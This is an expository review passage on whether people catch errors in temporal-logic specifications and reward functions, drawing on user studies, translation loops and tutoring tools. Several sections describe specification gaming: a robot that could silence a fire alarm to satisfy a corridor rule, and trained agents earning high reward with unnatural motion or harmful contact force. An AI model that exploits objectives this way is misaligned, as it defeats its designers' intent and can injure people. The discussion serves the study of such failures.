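Missing numbers are the easiest omission to notice, because nobody can finish the formula without them. An engineer may guess a number, but the guess then appears in the translation, where the operator can object to it. Some interactive tools prompt the user for missing details before translating.

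Experts labelled 341 of the 3,556 requirements that Ye and Yin assembled, or just under 10%, as lacking a threshold, time limit, trigger or similar detail. Ye and Yin included defective requirements on purpose, and they warn against using the mix in their test set to estimate how common the defects are. The labels also cover only gaps that an expert could notice by reading. A requirement that omits something too obvious to state reads as complete, so the experts would probably have judged it well specified.

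### The robot that switches the alarm off

Suppose a fire alarm is ringing and the robot has a parcel to deliver at the far end of the corridor. The alarm switch is on a wall outside the corridor, within the robot's reach. Each state below again lists the alarm first and the robot second.

| What happens | Trace | (not corridor) until alarm_off |
|---|---|---|
| Staff put out the fire and silence the alarm, and the robot enters | on/out, on/out, off/in | satisfies |
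| The robot silences the alarm and enters while the fire is burning | on/out, on/out, off/in | satisfies |

The two traces are identical because the formula's basic facts record only whether the alarm is silent and whether the robot is in the corridor. No formula written with those two facts can permit the first run and forbid the second. The standing rule, "always (alarm on implies not corridor)", permits both. A reader who checked every possible trace would find nothing wrong, because the traces don't record the difference between the runs.

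The engineer could add a fact for pressing the switch and write "always not presses_switch". The robot could still cut the power to the alarm or cover the smoke detector, and each would need its own fact and rule. A more general condition is that the alarm should behave as it would without the robot. An LTL formula can't state this directly, because it is evaluated on one trace at a time and the condition compares the actual trace with one that didn't happen.

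The engineer could also tell the planning program that the robot has no control over the alarm. The program would then never plan to press the switch. But this assumption about the building could be false.

The operator mentioned the alarm because it normally signals danger. The operator wanted the robot to stay out until the corridor was safe, and a silent alarm is good evidence of safety only as long as nobody tampers with it. People rarely explain this to each other, since a human porter given the same instruction would understand it.

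### Requests that never arrive

A common hardware requirement is that every request is eventually granted, or "always (request implies eventually grant)" in LTL. Each trace below lists what happens in each state, and the last state repeats forever.

| Trace | Verdict |
|---|---|
| request, grant, nothing | satisfies |
| request, nothing, nothing | violates |
| nothing, nothing, nothing | satisfies |

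The last trace satisfies the rule vacuously, meaning only because the situation the rule governs never arises. That is harmless if nobody happened to make a request. But if a designer forgot to connect the request wire, every run of the circuit looks like the last trace, and the checking program still reports that the circuit meets its specification. The author wanted a circuit that receives requests and grants them, but stated only what should follow a request.

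A robot can satisfy the standing rule about the corridor in the same way by disabling the alarm before it first rings.

Engineers can detect vacuous satisfaction by testing a stronger rule. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe the method as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. In the example, the engineer replaces "eventually grant" with a condition that is never true, so the new rule means that no request ever occurs. If the circuit satisfies this rule too, the original result did not depend on granting requests.

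Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh developed an efficient way to detect vacuity while checking hardware at IBM. They reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first checking runs on a new design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment.

The 20% is a rule of thumb from one group's experience, and it applies to first runs, when a design has the most faults. It is also not the share of formulas that were wrong, since in cases like the disconnected wire the formula is fine and the circuit is at fault. Later experience was more mixed. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, mentions reports that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that a user may wait a long time for a warning of no interest. Ben-David also worked on the paper that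 gave the 20% figure. Purandare and Somenzi write only that such passes "often" signal problems, which seems the safer claim.

An English translation is unlikely to reveal vacuity, because vacuity usually depends on the system as well as the formula. "Every request is eventually granted" is a good rule for a circuit that receives requests, but it holds vacuously for one that never does. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that it is unclear how even to define vacuity without a system to check. Reading several rules together can sometimes expose vacuity, for example if another rule in the same specification forbids all requests.

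### Reward functions written by trained users

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and its formal objective is called a reward function. The function assigns a number to each step the system takes, and the learning program searches for behaviour with the highest total, usually counting later rewards for less. A reward function therefore ranks behaviours, whereas an LTL formula sorts them into allowed and forbidden. If the numbers are wrong, the program may learn behaviour the designer didn't want because that behaviour has a higher total.

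In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to write a reward function for an agent in a small simulated grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal was for the agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. A correct answer was 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step.

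The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Booth and colleagues call them experts, but people could qualify by having taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. Each had an hour, thought aloud and had to train an agent at least three times. They received $40, and those with the ten best agents earned another $10. The positions of the food and water changed each time they trained a new agent, and the reward function was supposed to work for all positions.

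| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reward function correct with food and water in adjacent corners | 83% (25 of 30) |
| Reward function correct with food and water in opposite corners | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Reward function failed to encode the task for every position | 53% (16 of 30) |
| Chose numbers by judging how good each state was | 83% |
| Mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent may revisit states | 30% |

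Booth and colleagues checked whether a function was correct by calculating the best behaviour under it and comparing that with the best behaviour for the real task. A designer's function was therefore not judged wrong just because an agent had learned badly from it.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. They gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Although each number looks sensible on its own, Booth and colleagues found that the best behaviour under this reward function was to stay at the water and drink forever.

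A rough calculation shows why. It assumes the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and loses 1 on the other, an average of 0.17 per step. An agent that walks to the food usually becomes thirsty on the way and then loses 1 on every step back to the water, so its average is slightly below zero. The designer ranked the four states reasonably, but an agent still gets more total reward by starving beside the water than by eating.

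Another participant recognised this problem. They said that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, and that penalising it for being both made matters worse, because the agent would stay at the water. Yet the function they submitted gave 0.5 for the first state and −0.05 for the second, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward functions, meaning they tuned them too closely to one algorithm or setting. This finding is less secure because the researchers tested the functions with three standard algorithms instead of each participant's own, and a participant could have made a good choice for the algorithm they were using. They also counted overfitting whenever an earlier attempt beat the final choice on any of the three by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000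 episodes, which is only four steps per 200-step episode. Some differences were much larger, though. One participant abandoned a function that scored about 138,000 with one of the standard algorithms and chose another that scored about 1,000.

The study by Booth and colleagues only weakly supports the view that intent is incomplete, because they had told participants exactly what counted as success. Most of the errors look more like the misconceptions about "until", because people misunderstood what the formal language does with the numbers they gave it. The study is more useful as a test of whether people correct a specification after seeing its results. Participants saw results as they tried about four different reward functions on average, but more than half still submitted a wrong one. Some had probably seen their function work when the food was close to the water. A bad result was also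 ambiguous, since an agent may fail because the reward is wrong or because it hasn't learned well.

Researchers make these errors as well as students. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple checks for reward functions and applied them to published research on self-driving cars. They found flaws in nearly all of the functions.

### Later studies of reward design

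Later researchers have tried giving designers better feedback. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Booth and Knox, used the same food-and-water task with 11 practitioners. They introduced a score that compares a reward function with a person's preferences between pairs of behaviours. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total, so a function that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. With the score, participants were 41% more successful at picking reward functions that trained good agents. However, they only had to choose between finished functions, which is easier than writing one.

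In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by watching pairs of video clips and choosing the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score, and 20% otherwise.

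The groups had only six and five members. The standard error for the group without the score was also 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's function worked nearly always and the other four almost never did. One more success in that group would have changed the result considerably. Still, four near-total failures are striking, because everyone in the group could see the total reward for both clips in each pair and check whether their weights favoured the right one. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average.

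Language models now write many reward functions, but the problem remains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated methods that propose a reward function, train an agent, examine the result and revise the function. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. On tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, nine of the 67 agents earned more than 75% of the task's standard reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also programmed one robot to hop backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned about as much reward.

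People wrote those standard rewards, presumably wanting the robot to walk or crawl roughly as a person does, but the rewards don't require it. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the standard reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. These are better examples of unstated intent than the food-and-water task, because the missing conditions were too obvious for anyone to question.

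### When the intent is not settled beforehand

It is hard to say whether a specification matches its author's intent when the author has no view about some of the behaviours it allows. If a robot's operator has never considered whether the robot may wait in a doorway, a formula that allows it doesn't contradict anything the operator wants. Calling the formula mistaken may treat an undecided question as an error.

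Ye and Yin claim that authors correct gaps at once when they see the consequences, which offers a reply to this view. An operator who watched the robot silence a fire alarm would object immediately, and the speed of the objection suggests that the operator already had the preference but had never put it into words. If so, the formula was wrong from the start in the ordinary sense. This reply works well for conditions too obvious to state, and probably for most missing thresholds.

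Showing people a video of a robot's behavior doesn't work if they can't see the consequence. A video of a robot scratching a patient's itch, for example, doesn't show how hard it is pressing. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for simple arm movements, but only at 0.36 for tasks that involved caring for a patient. Problems with the benchmark's scores could explain part of that gap, but the researchers also suggest that success in the patient care tasks depends on things that are hard to see, such as contact force.

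People may also see the consequence and disagree about it. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so in the way they expected. For the patient-care tasks, they were highly confident in fewer than half of their ratings of naturalness. Two raters from the same research team are a very small sample, and they did agree about the humanoid robots, giving the lowest possible rating in 70 of 73 cases. But where they disagreed or were unsure, there was probably no settled intent for the reward function to match.

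Even a sincere, immediate and confident reaction may not settle what the rule should be. The operator who objects when the robot silences the alarm during a fire might be pleased when it does so after someone burns toast. The robot may be unable to tell the two situations apart, so the operator has to give up one of these preferences, and which one could depend on the case they saw first. The original formula is then better described as incomplete than as mistaken. Approving it would be partly a decision about what to want, and nobody could judge that decision right or wrong.

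Ye and Yin's main experiment can't show how people handle such cases, because a program played the user. For each requirement with a missing detail, the program consulted a corrected version that an expert had written in advance, so the right answer was always available and never changed.

The intent was also settled in advance in capture the flag and the coloured-lights questions, so those error rates leave out mistakes that come from unstated or undecided wishes. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that in many real tasks it is hard even to specify what counts as success, and that their method would not readily apply there.

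Researchers could measure this source of error by asking people to accept or reject a set of behaviours before they write a rule, and again after they see what the rule produces. If someone rejects a behaviour both times but writes a rule that allows it, they left out a wish they already had. If they accept it at first and reject it later, they probably formed the wish between the two rounds.

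## Does a plain-language translation let people catch errors?

Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment judged specifications no more accurately in English than in symbols. Ye and Yin report a result that seems to contradict this. Their system restates each machine-written formula in English, shows the restatement to the requester, and revises the formula until they accept it. On 500 requirements, four strong language models produced a correct formula on the first attempt 81% to 89% of the time. After the revisions, the reported accuracy rose to 98.0% to 99.2%.

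Both results can be right. The higher figures come from language models reading the restatements, so they are weak evidence about human readers. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since comparing a restatement with a request is easier than deciding whether every behaviour a rule permits is acceptable.

### One session of the loop

In the projector-blind session, a small language model translated a request that the blind "must remain closed" for five minutes into "eventually[0,300] closed". A separate back-translator then restated the formula as the blind being closed "at some point" in that time. The back-translator receives only the formula, so it can't copy the request's wording or silently correct the mistake.

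The first restatement said the blind must be closed "at some point", which plainly conflicts with "must remain closed" because a blind that opens after one second would satisfy it. The user asked for a revision and explained that "being closed at one instant is not enough". Given this explanation and the earlier request and formula, the model replaced "eventually" with "always". The new restatement matched the request, so the user accepted it after two rounds. The system stops after ten rounds if the user hasn't accepted a restatement.

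The user in this session was probably a program. Ye and Yin present the session as an example from their evaluation, and in the main part of that evaluation, language models decided whether to accept each restatement and wrote the corrections.

A reader who senses that something is wrong but can't say what would be of little help to the model. On a smaller set of requirements, Ye and Yin replaced the specific corrections with a standard message saying that the formula was wrong and the model should try again. Two strong models then got 88.0% and 89.9% right, compared with 98.0% and 99.5% with specific corrections. The lower scores are close to the same models' first-attempt scores on the full set.

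### What the percentages measure

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 81.4% to 89.0% | First formulas that matched the intended meaning (four strongest models, 500 requirements) |
| 98.0% to 99.2% | Requirements for which the automated judge accepted a formula within ten rounds (same models and requirements) |
| 99.5% (398 of 400) | Decisions on which the automated judge agreed with experts |
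| 99.2% (629 of 634) | Formulas accepted by the automated judge that experts found correct |
| 72.1% (202 of 280) | Sessions in which a human participant accepted a formula |

Ye and Yin call the figures in the first two rows accuracy, but the first row counts formulas that are correct and the second counts formulas that the judge accepts. The judge was a panel of three language models that voted on whether the restatement matched the request. The difference is not a serious problem because the judge seldom accepted wrong formulas. In the test against expert labels, it rejected 150 of 151 wrong formulas and accepted 248 of 249 correct ones. If the error rate from the expert audit applied to the best models, their figure would fall only from 99.2% to about 98.4%.

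The audit is less informative about weak models. It covered 634 formulas, more than a single model could produce from 500 requirements, so it must combine several models or runs, but Ye and Yin don't say which. A weak model produces more wrong formulas, so a larger share of its formulas that the judge accepts could be wrong.

Some of the improvement probably came from the simulated user supplying missing details, not from reading restatements. Of the 500 requirements, 43 lacked a detail such as a threshold, which a model translating in one attempt could only guess. The loop detects such gaps and asks the user about them. For the model with the best first attempts, successes rose from 445 to 496, and up to 43 of those 51 extra successes could have come from the user's answers. This would also help explain why the newest models seemed stuck at about 89% without the loop. But another of the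 four models gained 88 successes, so at least 45 of those requirements had nothing missing, and the corrections must have repaired real translation errors.

Restating a formula in English seems to help language models judge it. Two models that compared the request directly with the formula agreed with experts 92.8% and 94.4% of the time, while a panel that read English restatements agreed with them 99.5% of the time. But the panel had three voters and a different set of cases, so the restatements may not account for the whole difference. Fang and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked models to write questions about ambiguous requirements. GPT-4o identified the real ambiguity in 67.1% of its questions when it compared several candidate formulas, and in 94.6% when it compared English restatements of them.

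Neither comparison involved human readers. Language models are trained on far more English than temporal logic, so a translation may help them more than it helps people who have just learned the notation, such as the capture-the-flag participants.

### What the human participants did

Ye and Yin also replaced the simulated user with people. The participants wrote 40 requirements, and each went through the loop with all seven models, for a total of 280 sessions. People accepted a formula in 202 of them.

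Nobody appears to have checked whether those 202 formulas were correct. The expert audit covered only formulas that the automated judge had accepted. The appendix on the human sessions also leaves out how many people took part, what they knew about logic and how the researchers recruited them. Ye and Yin write that the sessions confirm the loop's reliability, but an acceptance rate alone can't establish that.

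Another of their experiments shows that careless users raise the acceptance rate even as fewer requirements end up with a correct formula. They made the automated judge wrongly accept formulas at a rate of 10% and checked the results independently. For a mid-sized model, the share of requirements that ended in acceptance rose to 92.0%, while the share with a correct formula fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. For the strongest model, every requirement ended in acceptance, but correctness fell from 99.5% to 97.4%.

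The human sessions provide some indirect evidence against the idea that people approve whatever they see. One of the seven models was very weak and had got only 6.8% of the 500 requirements right at the first attempt. With this model, participants accepted 3 formulas and sent 297 corrections. Even if all three were wrong, participants approved a wrong formula for at most three of their 40 requirements. They did far better than the capture-the-flag participants, who misjudged more than half of the invalid specifications.

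However, the weak model's mistakes were often crude. In one automated session, the requirement was to keep a laundry-room fan running for 240 seconds. The model produced a formula requiring the fan to run at all times, with the same condition written twice, and it never corrected the time limit in ten rounds. Anyone reading the restatement could see that it was wrong. The participants may also have learned what to look for, since each requirement went through seven models.

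Strong models make fewer and subtler mistakes. With one of them, participants accepted all 40 formulas after 12 corrections in total. If the model's first formulas were wrong as often as in the main evaluation, about five of the 40 would have been wrong, and 12 corrections could easily have fixed them. But participants would also have accepted a wrong formula if they overlooked its error. To measure how often this happens, researchers could take formulas for people's own requests, plant known errors in some, and count how many restatements of the wrong formulas people approve.

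### Wrong formulas that the judge accepted

Ye and Yin print several sessions from the automated evaluation, and two of the formulas the judge accepted appear to be wrong. In one, a drone had to reach an altitude between 78 and 82 metres within 40 seconds and stay there for the following five minutes. The model's first formula was a reasonable encoding:

eventually[0,40] (in band and always[0,300] in band)

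The simulated user rejected it and complained that the five minutes must start when the drone reaches the band. The formula already said so. After seven more attempts, the judge accepted this instead:

(not in band) until[0,40] (in band and always[0,300] in band)

The same paper defines "until" so that the first condition must still hold when the second begins. The drone would have to be inside and outside the band at once, so no flight can satisfy the formula. Under the usual LTL definition, a flight could satisfy it, but a drone that passed briefly through the band before settling there would violate it. The restatement read naturally because English speakers don't expect "outside the band until it reaches the band" to include the moment of arrival.

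The other requirement was that a car's hazard lights must start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses the hazard switch or the car places an emergency call. The accepted formula, as printed, is:

(switch implies eventually[0,0.5] flashing) and (call implies eventually[0,0.5] flashing)

Unlike the six earlier attempts, the formula has no "always" in front, so it covers only a switch press or a call at the very start. If the driver presses the switch ten seconds later and the lights never flash, the formula is still satisfied. According to the restatement, both rules must hold, and "if the driver presses the switch, the lights flash" sounds like it applies to every press. A panel of language models overlooked the missing "always" for the same reason that people find it hard to notice in ordinary English.

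The back-translator can also make a correct formula look wrong. One request was for a battery to charge faster whenever solar generation is greater than household demand. The model wrote the correct formula on its first try, but the back-translator rendered "greater than" as "not equal to". The simulated user objected, the model produced the same formula again, and this continued for all ten rounds. This kind of mistake only wastes time, but the back-translator could also describe a wrong formula as if it matched the request, and the user would then have no reason to object.

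These printed sessions are illustrations, so they can't show how often the judge made such mistakes. The expert audit is a better guide, and it found that five of 634 formulas were wrong.

### Comparing a restatement and judging consequences

The user in the blind session could find the mistake by comparing a few words, because the request contained "must remain closed" and the restatement contained "at some point". Participants in capture the flag had no such request to check against. Even with an accurate English version, they had to think of the case where the robot reaches the flag and stays there.

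The loop makes the easier task possible, but only some errors show up in it.

| Error | What an accurate restatement contains | Can the user find it by comparing? |
|---|---|---|
| The blind formula has "eventually" in place of "always" | The blind is closed at some point | Yes, the words conflict |
| A two-second deadline counts from the start of the run, when the request counts it from a car's arrival at a parking zone | The rule applies throughout the first two seconds | Yes, if the restatement mentions the starting point |
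| The hazard-light formula lacks "always" | If the driver presses the switch, the lights flash | Only if the restatement adds that the rule covers a single moment |
| The corridor request doesn't mention a second alarm | Nothing about a second alarm | No |

The case in the last row most resembles capture the flag. An accurate restatement leaves out whatever the request left out, so the operator sees no conflict and accepts it. The loop has produced a formula that matches the request, but the robot may still drive in when the alarm rings again.

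In Ye and Yin's main evaluation, the judge compared the restatement only with the request or an expert's corrected version of it. The evaluation therefore shows that a loop can make a formula match a sentence very reliably, but it doesn't test whether people notice that their own sentence permits something they would hate.

This suggests that the English version in capture the flag might have helped more if participants also had a sentence to compare it with. Someone who had asked a robot to "reach the flag and then bring it home" would probably have noticed a restatement that let the robot be home before reaching the flag. Neither study tested this.

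### The steps between an error and its discovery

A person can catch a wrong formula by reading a translation only if the translation expresses the formula faithfully and the reader understands it in the intended sense, notices the unwanted consequence, and then rejects the formula. The percentages below are invented to show how these four steps combine. Each is the share of errors for which that step succeeds, out of those for which the previous step succeeded.

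| Step | The formula doesn't match the request | The request left out a condition |
|---|---|---|
| The translation is faithful | 95% | 95% |
| The reader understands it as intended | 90% | 90% |
| The reader notices the unwanted consequence | 90% | 20% |
| The reader rejects the formula | 95% | 95% |
| Errors caught | 73% | 16% |

In the middle column, every step works at least nine times in ten, but together they miss more than a quarter of the errors. In the right-hand column, where the error is an omitted condition, nearly all the loss comes from readers failing to notice the consequence. Doubling the chance that they notice it would raise the share of errors caught from 16% to 32%, while a perfect translator would raise it to only 17%.

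With the same invented numbers, if a model writes 11 wrong formulas in every 100 and all 11 fail to match their requests, readers would catch about eight, leaving three. If all 11 came from omitted conditions, about nine would remain. This assumes that every rejected formula ends up correct and that nobody makes a correct formula wrong.

Fang and colleagues tested the first step by having two people with STL experience check back-translations of candidate formulas. GPT-4o preserved the overall meaning in 95.2% of them, and the weakest of the five models did so in 90.8%. The translator got temporal operators and numbers wrong about as often as everything else, roughly 5% of the time. A fixed template should be more accurate than a prompted language model, although its sentences may be harder to understand.

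The second step depends on how readers interpret ambiguous English, and practitioners disagree about whether "if" means "only if". The capture-the-flag scores reflect the second and third steps together, and readers often failed that task. The last step has received the least attention. A reader may notice something odd but assume the engineer has dealt with it elsewhere. Participants in the human sessions sent 730 corrections in total, so they were at least willing to object.

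### Checking fragments and asking questions first

*nl2spec* involves the user at a different point. It shows which phrase of the request produced which fragment of the formula, and the user edits any fragment that is wrong. Five experts wrote 36 test sentences that they expected a language model to find difficult. The tool translated 16 of them (44.4%) correctly at the first attempt, and a total of 31 (86.1%) after at most three rounds of edits.

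One of the sentences was "whenever a holds, b holds as well". The tool produced "always (a and b)", which requires a to hold all the time. Changing the fragment for "b holds as well" into an implication fixed this. Another sentence required b to hold "in the next two steps" whenever a holds. The tool translated this as exactly two steps later, but the expert had meant now or one step later. Pairing the phrase with its fragment puts the mistake next to the words that caused it, so the user doesn't have to search a long restatement.

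The developers seem to have made these repairs themselves, and they knew what each expert had intended. The 86.1% therefore shows that most of the errors were easy to repair once found, but not how many a typical user would find. The user also has to read fragments of LTL, which Ye and Yin see as the method's main drawback. A list of fragments may also be poor at revealing a missing "always", because a request such as "if the alarm is on, stay outside" contains no phrase to pair with "always".

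Fang and colleagues' system asks users to clarify their wording before it settles on a translation. It first looks for vague wording, such as a signal that "should decrease" by an unstated amount, and asks the user for the missing value. It then checks for ambiguity by generating several candidate formulas, restating them in English and having a language model compare the restatements. If they differ on when a 30-second period starts, for example, the system asks the user when it should start. The user sees only the question, so they don't have to notice the ambiguity themselves.

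Ten people, each with at least three years' experience of reading and writing STL, tested the questions. After they answered, the final formula was correct for between 91.5% and 98.4% of the defective requirements, depending on the dataset and the type of defect. But the requirements came from existing datasets, so the participants had to imagine what the author wanted, which a real author would know if they had thought about it. When different participants clarified the same requirement, their answers led to matching formulas in 87.2% of pairs.

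Questions asked before translation can't catch a mistake made afterwards. In the worked example about the two signals, the printed formula counted the 30 seconds from the wrong moment even though the user had just clarified the starting point. A faithful restatement of the formula would have given the user a good chance of noticing. Questions and restatements address different errors, so a tool could sensibly use both. This would take more of the user's time, though, and the questions alone took an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement.

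### English-like notations

A designer can avoid some translation errors by having people write and read the same restricted English. Czepa and Zdun, in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, compare LTL with Event Processing Language (EPL), a language for queries about streams of events, and with specification patterns, which are fixed phrases for common kinds of rule. Organisations use such rules to check that business processes follow regulations and that software keeps to its planned structure.

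In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) asked 215 participants to write specifications in LTL, EPL or the patterns. Those who used the patterns produced more correct specifications overall than the others. More advanced participants seemed to do equally well with the patterns and EPL.

This is better evidence for English-like notation than the capture-the-flag experiment, but for a different kind of help. Replacing the symbol for "until" with the word still leaves the writer to work out the structure of the rule, whereas a pattern supplies it. The engineer in the corridor example could choose a phrase for "never" and a phrase for the period it covers, and the pattern would add the "always" that people often forget. In the studies by Greenman and colleagues, writers made far more errors than readers, so a notation could also help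 them more.

A program can convert such patterns into LTL automatically, as *On the Understandability of Semantic Constraints for Behavioral Software Architecture Compliance* explains. The sentence that a reviewer approves then determines the formula, so an unfaithful translation is much less likely than with a language model. The reviewer still has to understand the phrases as the designer defined them. In the patterns collected by Dwyer and colleagues, a rule that applies "between" two events does not apply if the second event never happens. The rule "the robot is never in the corridor between the alarm starting and the alarm stopping" would therefore let the robot in during an alarm that never stops. The collection has a separate phrase, "after … until", for rules that should apply even then, but few people would guess the difference from the English.

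## Do training and examples of behaviour help?

Reviewers can learn what phrases such as "after … until" mean in a specification. They can also look at examples of what a specification allows, which lets them judge the behaviour itself rather than a description of it. Hurley and colleagues tested whether people judge STL specifications better after drawing examples. Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, but average accuracy was 65% and did not differ significantly between those who drew examples and those who didn't. Examples chosen by a program look more promising, although the best evidence for them comes from other formal languages.

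### Drawing example paths before answering

The experiment again used robots on a grid. A blue robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of the stationary red robots. Participants saw a starting map and a specification that used "always" and "eventually" but not "until". They then decided whether every path that obeyed the specification would win. They could answer only "valid" or "invalid", so random guessing would score 50%.

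Fifty-five adults completed the experiment, most of them volunteers from the general public. They watched videos and worked through a tutorial with practice questions. Each then judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols and earned $15 plus $2 per correct answer.

One group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The other two also had to draw paths to support their answers. They drew three paths that obeyed the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification. After three rejections in a row, a participant could give up and guess, but the guess counted as wrong.

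| Condition | People | Excluded for giving up | Accuracy (mean and standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paths | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Own paths, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Own paths, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out four people who thought aloud while they worked. All three groups did significantly better than guessing, and the differences between them were not significant (p = 0.453).

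The groups were small, so the exercise could still have helped. By a rough calculation from the table, the true effect of drawing paths with feedback could be anywhere from six percentage points worse to 16 better. Excluding people who gave up may also have hidden part of any benefit. If those people would have scored badly, leaving them out raised the average most in the group that drew no paths, which lost four of its 17 members. But even a 16-point gain, from 62% to 78%, would leave more than a fifth of the answers wrong.

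### Why the exercise helped so little

Many participants could not produce correct examples. Without feedback, 34% of the paths they drew broke the specification. Some participants missed a time limit by one step, some ignored a whole condition, and some drew paths too short to be meaningful. In the group with feedback, the program rejected 108 of 506 paths.

Correct examples did not always lead to correct answers either. People who drew paths that satisfied a specification were right more often than others when the specification was valid, but less often when it was invalid.

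For example, suppose a specification lets the robot take up to 40 steps to reach the target, although the game allows only 30. A participant might draw paths that arrive after 10, 15 and 20 steps, see that they obey the specification and win, and wrongly answer "valid". A path that arrives after 35 steps also obeys the specification but loses, so the specification is invalid. Another participant might correctly answer "invalid" after drawing a robot that never reaches the target. That path breaks the specification, so it doesn't show that the specification is invalid, and the participant is right by luck.

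Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing paths may have focused people on a small part of what the specification allowed. This fits the idea that reviewers stop after thinking of one good case, since the exercise asked them for three good cases before they approved anything. One participant, unprompted, looked for bad cases instead: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot couldn't get tagged, the participant checked whether it could still run out of time.

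The researchers recommend training people to look for failures in this way. They also wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants would do better than specialists in logic, because people in those jobs look for cases that meet a rule but defeat its purpose. They did not test either idea.

They also point out that participants had only one session, while much of the research that finds strong benefits from active learning lasted a semester or more. Feedback did seem to make the work less unpleasant. Fourteen people complained of confusion or frustration, including eight in the group that drew paths without feedback and one in the group that got feedback.

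### Comparing 65% with the earlier 45%

These participants averaged 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier capture-the-flag experiment. Random guessing would have given them 50%, but only 33% in the earlier experiment, where participants chose among three answers. The higher average therefore does not mean that these participants were better at judging specifications.

The figures are not comparable even after adjusting for guessing. The adjustment assumes that people either knew the answer or guessed evenly. Under that assumption, the later participants knew about 30% of the answers and the earlier ones about 18%, but the earlier participants favoured "valid", so they were not guessing evenly. The later game was also simpler to win because the robot did not have to return home, though its specifications were longer. Any of these changes could have affected the average, and the two experiments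 can't separate their effects.

### Practice aimed at known misconceptions

Everyone in the grid experiment received the same introduction, whereas the LTL Tutor, an online practice program, adapts its questions to each learner's mistakes. The program generates a random formula with at most four basic facts and translates it into English (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025, *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*). It then alters the formula to match known misconceptions and offers the results as wrong answers.

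One question asks for a formula meaning that whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on then or later.

| Possible answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| always (engine implies eventually headlight) | Correct |
| engine implies eventually headlight | The learner thinks the rule applies in every state without "always" |
| always (engine implies headlight) | The learner thinks "eventually" applies without being written |
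| eventually (engine implies headlight) | The learner confuses one state with every state |

Replacing "implies" with "and" would also produce a wrong formula, but few learners would choose that formula, and a teacher would learn little from those who did. After a wrong answer, the tutor shows an example trace and explains how the chosen formula relates to the correct one. Once a learner has made five mistakes, it also explains the misconception that best accounts for them. Later questions focus on the learner's weak points.

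By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 23% of their answers were wrong. The program does not collect identifying information, but many of its users are instructors who set it for their classes. The most common error, 29% of the wrong answers, was expecting an "always" that the formula didn't contain. Some other errors may have come from the English translations. The program translates unusual formulas piece by piece, which produces sentences such as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds".

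These figures count users' mistakes and don't show whether users learned. Users answered about nine questions each on average. They gave 530 wrong answers in total, so at most 106 people could have made five mistakes, and most users never reached the explanations of misconceptions.

To find out whether learners improve, Prasad and colleagues in *Eventually, Understanding* model the chance of a correct answer against the number of questions a person has already answered. The model allows for differences between people and between formulas. This matters because the tutor keeps choosing questions that a learner finds hard, so the raw error rate could stay level while the learner improves. Still, any improvement could also come from lectures in the same course. A fairer test would be to give the tutor to half of a class and, some weeks later, ask everyone to write formulas with no options to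 choose from.

One of the published rules for generating wrong answers also seems to contain a mistake. To test the belief that "x until y" doesn't require y ever to happen, the rule adds "and eventually y" to the formula. But "x until y" already requires y to happen, so the new formula has the same meaning and can't serve as a wrong answer. The belief was common among the students in *Little Tricky Logic*, so a tutor should be able to test it.

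### Traces on which two formulas disagree

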